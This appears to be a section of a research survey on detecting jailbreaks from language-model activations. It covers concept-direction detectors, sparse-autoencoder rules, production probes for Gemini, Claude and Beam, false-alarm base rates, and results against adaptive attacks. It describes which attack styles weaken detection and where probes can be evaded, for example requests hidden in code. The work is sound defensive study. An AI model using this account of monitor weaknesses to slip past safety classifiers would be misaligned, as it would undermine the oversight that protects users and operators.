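*JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) bases a detector on the idea that a jailbreak leaves the signal for harm in place and adds something that overrides it. The detector flags a prompt only if it activates both a "toxic concept" direction and a "jailbreak concept" direction.

To compute the toxic direction $v_t$, they paired 30 harmful prompts with 30 harmless ones at random, subtracted the activations at the last token of each pair, and took the main direction of the differences. The jailbreak direction $v_j$ came from jailbreaks and plain harmful prompts in the same way. For each direction they used the layer where the two groups differed most. A new prompt $x$ then gets two scores:

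$$s_t = \cos\big(h(x) - \bar h_{\text{harmless}},\, v_t\big), \qquad s_j = \cos\big(h(x) - \bar h_{\text{harmful}},\, v_j\big)$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation over a group of prompts. The first score is high if the prompt differs from harmless prompts in the way that harmful ones do. The second is high if it differs from plain harmful prompts in the way that jailbreaks do. A plain harmful request should score above the first threshold but not the second, and the model can refuse it on its own.

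The team tried to name each direction by listing the output words it most promotes. In Mistral 7B, the toxic direction promoted "caution" and "warning". The jailbreak direction varied with the attack. It promoted "yes" and "sure" for requests that another model had reworded, "character" and "persona" for role-play, and "decode" for encoded text. For optimised suffixes, the list began with "CHANT", "Subject", "plaat" and "bekan", even after the team had removed unreadable characters. The test still scored 0.97 on those suffixes, so it worked about as well when the "concept" had no evident name.

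#### Known and unknown attacks

Across nine attacks and five models, Zhang and colleagues report an average accuracy of 0.95 and an average F1 score of 0.94. The "accuracy" figures seem to be the share of jailbreaks caught, because several rival detectors in the same comparison score 0.00. The tests use equal numbers of jailbreaks and harmless prompts, so even a detector that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 0.50. If the figures are the share of jailbreaks caught, the two averages together imply false alarms on roughly 7% of harmless prompts.

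The 0.95 also comes from detectors given 30 examples of the attack they were tested on. The team tested unfamiliar attacks only on Mistral, computing the jailbreak direction from one attack and using it to detect another. Accuracy was usually above 0.84. Results were much worse when one of the two attacks was Puzzler, which gives the model clues to a harmful request without stating it. Accuracy was then about 0.75, but the F1 score was below 0.2, which points to many false alarms. In a separate test on prompts shared online that worked on all five models, accuracy ranged from 0.79 to 0.88.

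The attention heads that Yin and colleagues studied may respond more to the wording of a jailbreak than to harm. In another experiment relevant to this doubt, Zhang and colleagues replaced the harmful request in each of 850 role-play jailbreaks with a harmless one.

| Model | Harmless requests in jailbreak wording that still activated the toxic direction |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7% |
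| Vicuna 7B | 9% |
| Vicuna 13B | 81% |
| Mistral 7B | 81% |

In three models the direction seems to respond to the harm in the request. In the other two it responds to the role-play template whatever the template contains, so "toxic" is the wrong name for it, or at least an incomplete one. Accuracy on ordinary test sets would not have revealed this, because their harmless prompts are seldom written like jailbreaks.

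The same two directions can also change the model's behaviour. When the test flags a prompt, the full system adds the toxic direction to the activations and subtracts the jailbreak direction. This lowered the attacks' average success rate from 61% to 2%. With only one of the two changes, the rate was 12% or 13%, so both directions contribute.

#### Rules over dictionary features

In *LLMSymGuard*, Aswal and Hudelot (2025) wanted rules that a person could read and edit. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features on the first attention layer of Llama 3.2 1B, using 1,500 disguised harmful prompts. Only 473 features were active to any real extent. GPT-4.1 sorted these by the words that activated them and set aside 339 that responded mostly to filler, such as "here" in a phrase that every prompt contained. The remaining 134 had meaningful content, including one for crime and police.

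They then tried several rules on 250 harmful prompts from a different dataset and 250 harmless ones, all disguised in the same indirect style.

| Rule for blocking a prompt | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the 134 features is highly active | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| The features are highly active at least 8 times in total | 82.8% | 41.2% |
| At least 8 features are highly active on one token | 78.8% | 21.6% |
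| All 134 features are highly active | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B, for comparison | 39.2% | 0% |

The best rule catches twice as many harmful prompts as Llama Guard but blocks more than a fifth of harmless ones. These results may overstate its performance, because the researchers seem to have chosen each rule's settings by how well those settings worked on these same prompts. The test used new requests disguised in a style the detector had already seen, so it provides little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of attack.

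The rule that counts features on one token is only loosely connected to the prediction from interference. The features come from harmful text, so a harmful prompt should activate many of them even if their directions did not overlap. The rules are also harder to interpret than they seem. All 134 features responded to several categories of harm, and 131 responded to "illegal and dangerous activities", so a clear rule such as "eight of these features are active" doesn't show which concept caused the block.

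### Probes for deployed models

Using a second language model to read every conversation can roughly double a company's computing bill. A probe costs much less because it reuses activations the first model has already computed.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probe was about as accurate as asking Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro to judge the prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google now uses such probes in public versions of Gemini.

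Long prompts caused the most trouble. Many probes score each token and average the scores, so harmless text can dilute the signal. If 50 harmful tokens score 1 and all others score 0, the average is 0.5 in a prompt of 100 tokens but only 0.005 in one of 10,000. The team's new designs avoid this by taking the highest score, or the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens.

They also combined the probe with a language model, using two thresholds on the probe's score. The system accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination sent 8% of prompts to Flash and made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margin of uncertainty was wide. In another comparison, a combination outperformed Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost.

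*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a similar approach at Anthropic. A linear probe reads Claude Sonnet 4's activations at all layers together. The researchers trained it on graded labels from a larger classifier, so no person had to specify which internal features matter. They set each detector to block 0.1% of exchanges in WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations. At that setting, the probe was nearly as resistant to attacks as separate classifiers built from whole language models. Combining the probe with one of those classifiers improved robustness and reduced the computation needed.

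*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures. The team built a probe for Beam, a model from Reflection AI. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and updates a running summary of the conversation at every token, so it can raise an alarm halfway through an answer. They trained it on more than a million short, individually labelled stretches of conversation. A harmful request and the refusal that follows it therefore count as separate examples, and the alarm can end when the model declines.

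The probe caught 93.1% of harmful stretches in new conversations, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text. The team had set both to flag at most 5% of a validation set of harmless conversations. Running the probe on an additional graphics processor reduced Beam's output speed by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users.

The 5% false-alarm rate comes from conversations the team chose to be difficult, and harmless security work can look much like an attack. The rate on ordinary traffic should be lower. The 5% figure can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 0.1%, which is for general conversations.

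### When attacks are rare

Most people who use a chatbot are not attacking it, so even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can flag far more harmless prompts than attacks. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 is an attack and that a detector catches 95% of attacks. In a million prompts, it would catch 95 of the 100 attacks. If it also flagged 1% of the other 999,900 prompts, it would raise 9,999 false alarms.

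| False-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 48.7% |

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a company that blocked every flagged prompt would reject more than 100 harmless prompts for each attack it stopped. Accuracy on a balanced test set doesn't show this problem, because a detector that catches 95% of attacks with 1% false alarms is 97% accurate when half the inputs are attacks.

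A second stage is appealing because so few of the probe's alarms are real. Suppose a language model checks the 10,094 prompts flagged at the 1% rate and, like the probe, catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts. About 90 attacks and 100 harmless prompts remain, so nearly half of the final alarms are real, and the language model, which takes more compute than the probe, has read only about 1% of the traffic. Real systems will do somewhat worse, because a harmless prompt that misleads the probe is probably harder than average for the language model too.

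Counting alarms per user instead of judging each prompt alone also helps. With a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 30 attempts would set off about 28 alarms, while a typical harmless user who sends 30 prompts would set off 0.3 on average. The gap shrinks if the harmless user works in security and keeps asking the kind of question that triggers false alarms.

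### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Most detection rates reported so far come from attacks made before the detector existed or without taking it into account. Many detectors have been less effective against attackers who adapted to them, so results for the two kinds of attack need to be reported separately.

| Detector | Fixed attacks | Attacks adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Concept vectors (Li, Tan and colleagues) | 95.6–98.0% accuracy | – |
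| *FeatureLens* (Yang and colleagues) | 86.2–99.6% accuracy on unfamiliar attacks | – |
| *LLMSymGuard* (Aswal and Hudelot) | 78.8% caught, 21.6% false alarms | – |
| *JBShield* (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.95 on familiar attacks | 0.4–4.0% of attacks succeed on average, 18% in the worst case |
| Gemini probes (Kramár and colleagues) | About as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash | No significant reduction in success |
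| Beam probe (Alfano and colleagues) | 93.1% caught | – |

The seemingly excellent figures for *JBShield* come from its designers' own tests, which used 50 prompts for each model and kind of attack. They also apply to the full system, which changes the activations as well as detecting attacks. Tramèr's survey is a reason for caution, since some of the detectors he found implausible had also passed their designers' adaptive tests, probably because the attacks in those tests were too weak.

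Kramár and colleagues are much less optimistic about their own probes, although theirs are among the few that a company has widely deployed. They cite arguments from other work that stopping adaptive attacks is extremely hard and perhaps impossible.

Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that the security company Gray Swan had adapted to the model Beam. Adding the probe reduced the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attacks do not seem to have been adapted to the probe, so the result shows how well it works against skilled attackers who don't know it is there. An attack also counted as blocked if the probe flagged it at any point before the answer ended, by which time the user may have seen part of the answer.

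The team's automated attacker also succeeded more often with more attempts. When it could adjust its approach after each reply, it got Beam to pursue half of 100 harmful goals within 30 attempts and 84% within 256.

A harmfulness signal might hold up better than most things a detector could read, because a jailbreak has to leave the model able to understand the request, or the answer will be useless to the attacker. If understanding a request for a weapon required the model to represent it as harmful, hiding that signal would ruin the attack. Attacks on image classifiers lack this constraint, since a perturbed photograph only has to get the wrong label and doesn't need to keep any particular internal feature.

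Detection could fail if a model understands what a request asks for but doesn't represent it as harmful. This may have happened with the requests hidden in code that Chua and colleagues tested. The signal of harmfulness partly returned during the answer, so a probe that keeps running, as Beam's does, could still use it. But it would have to act before the harmful part of the answer reached the user.
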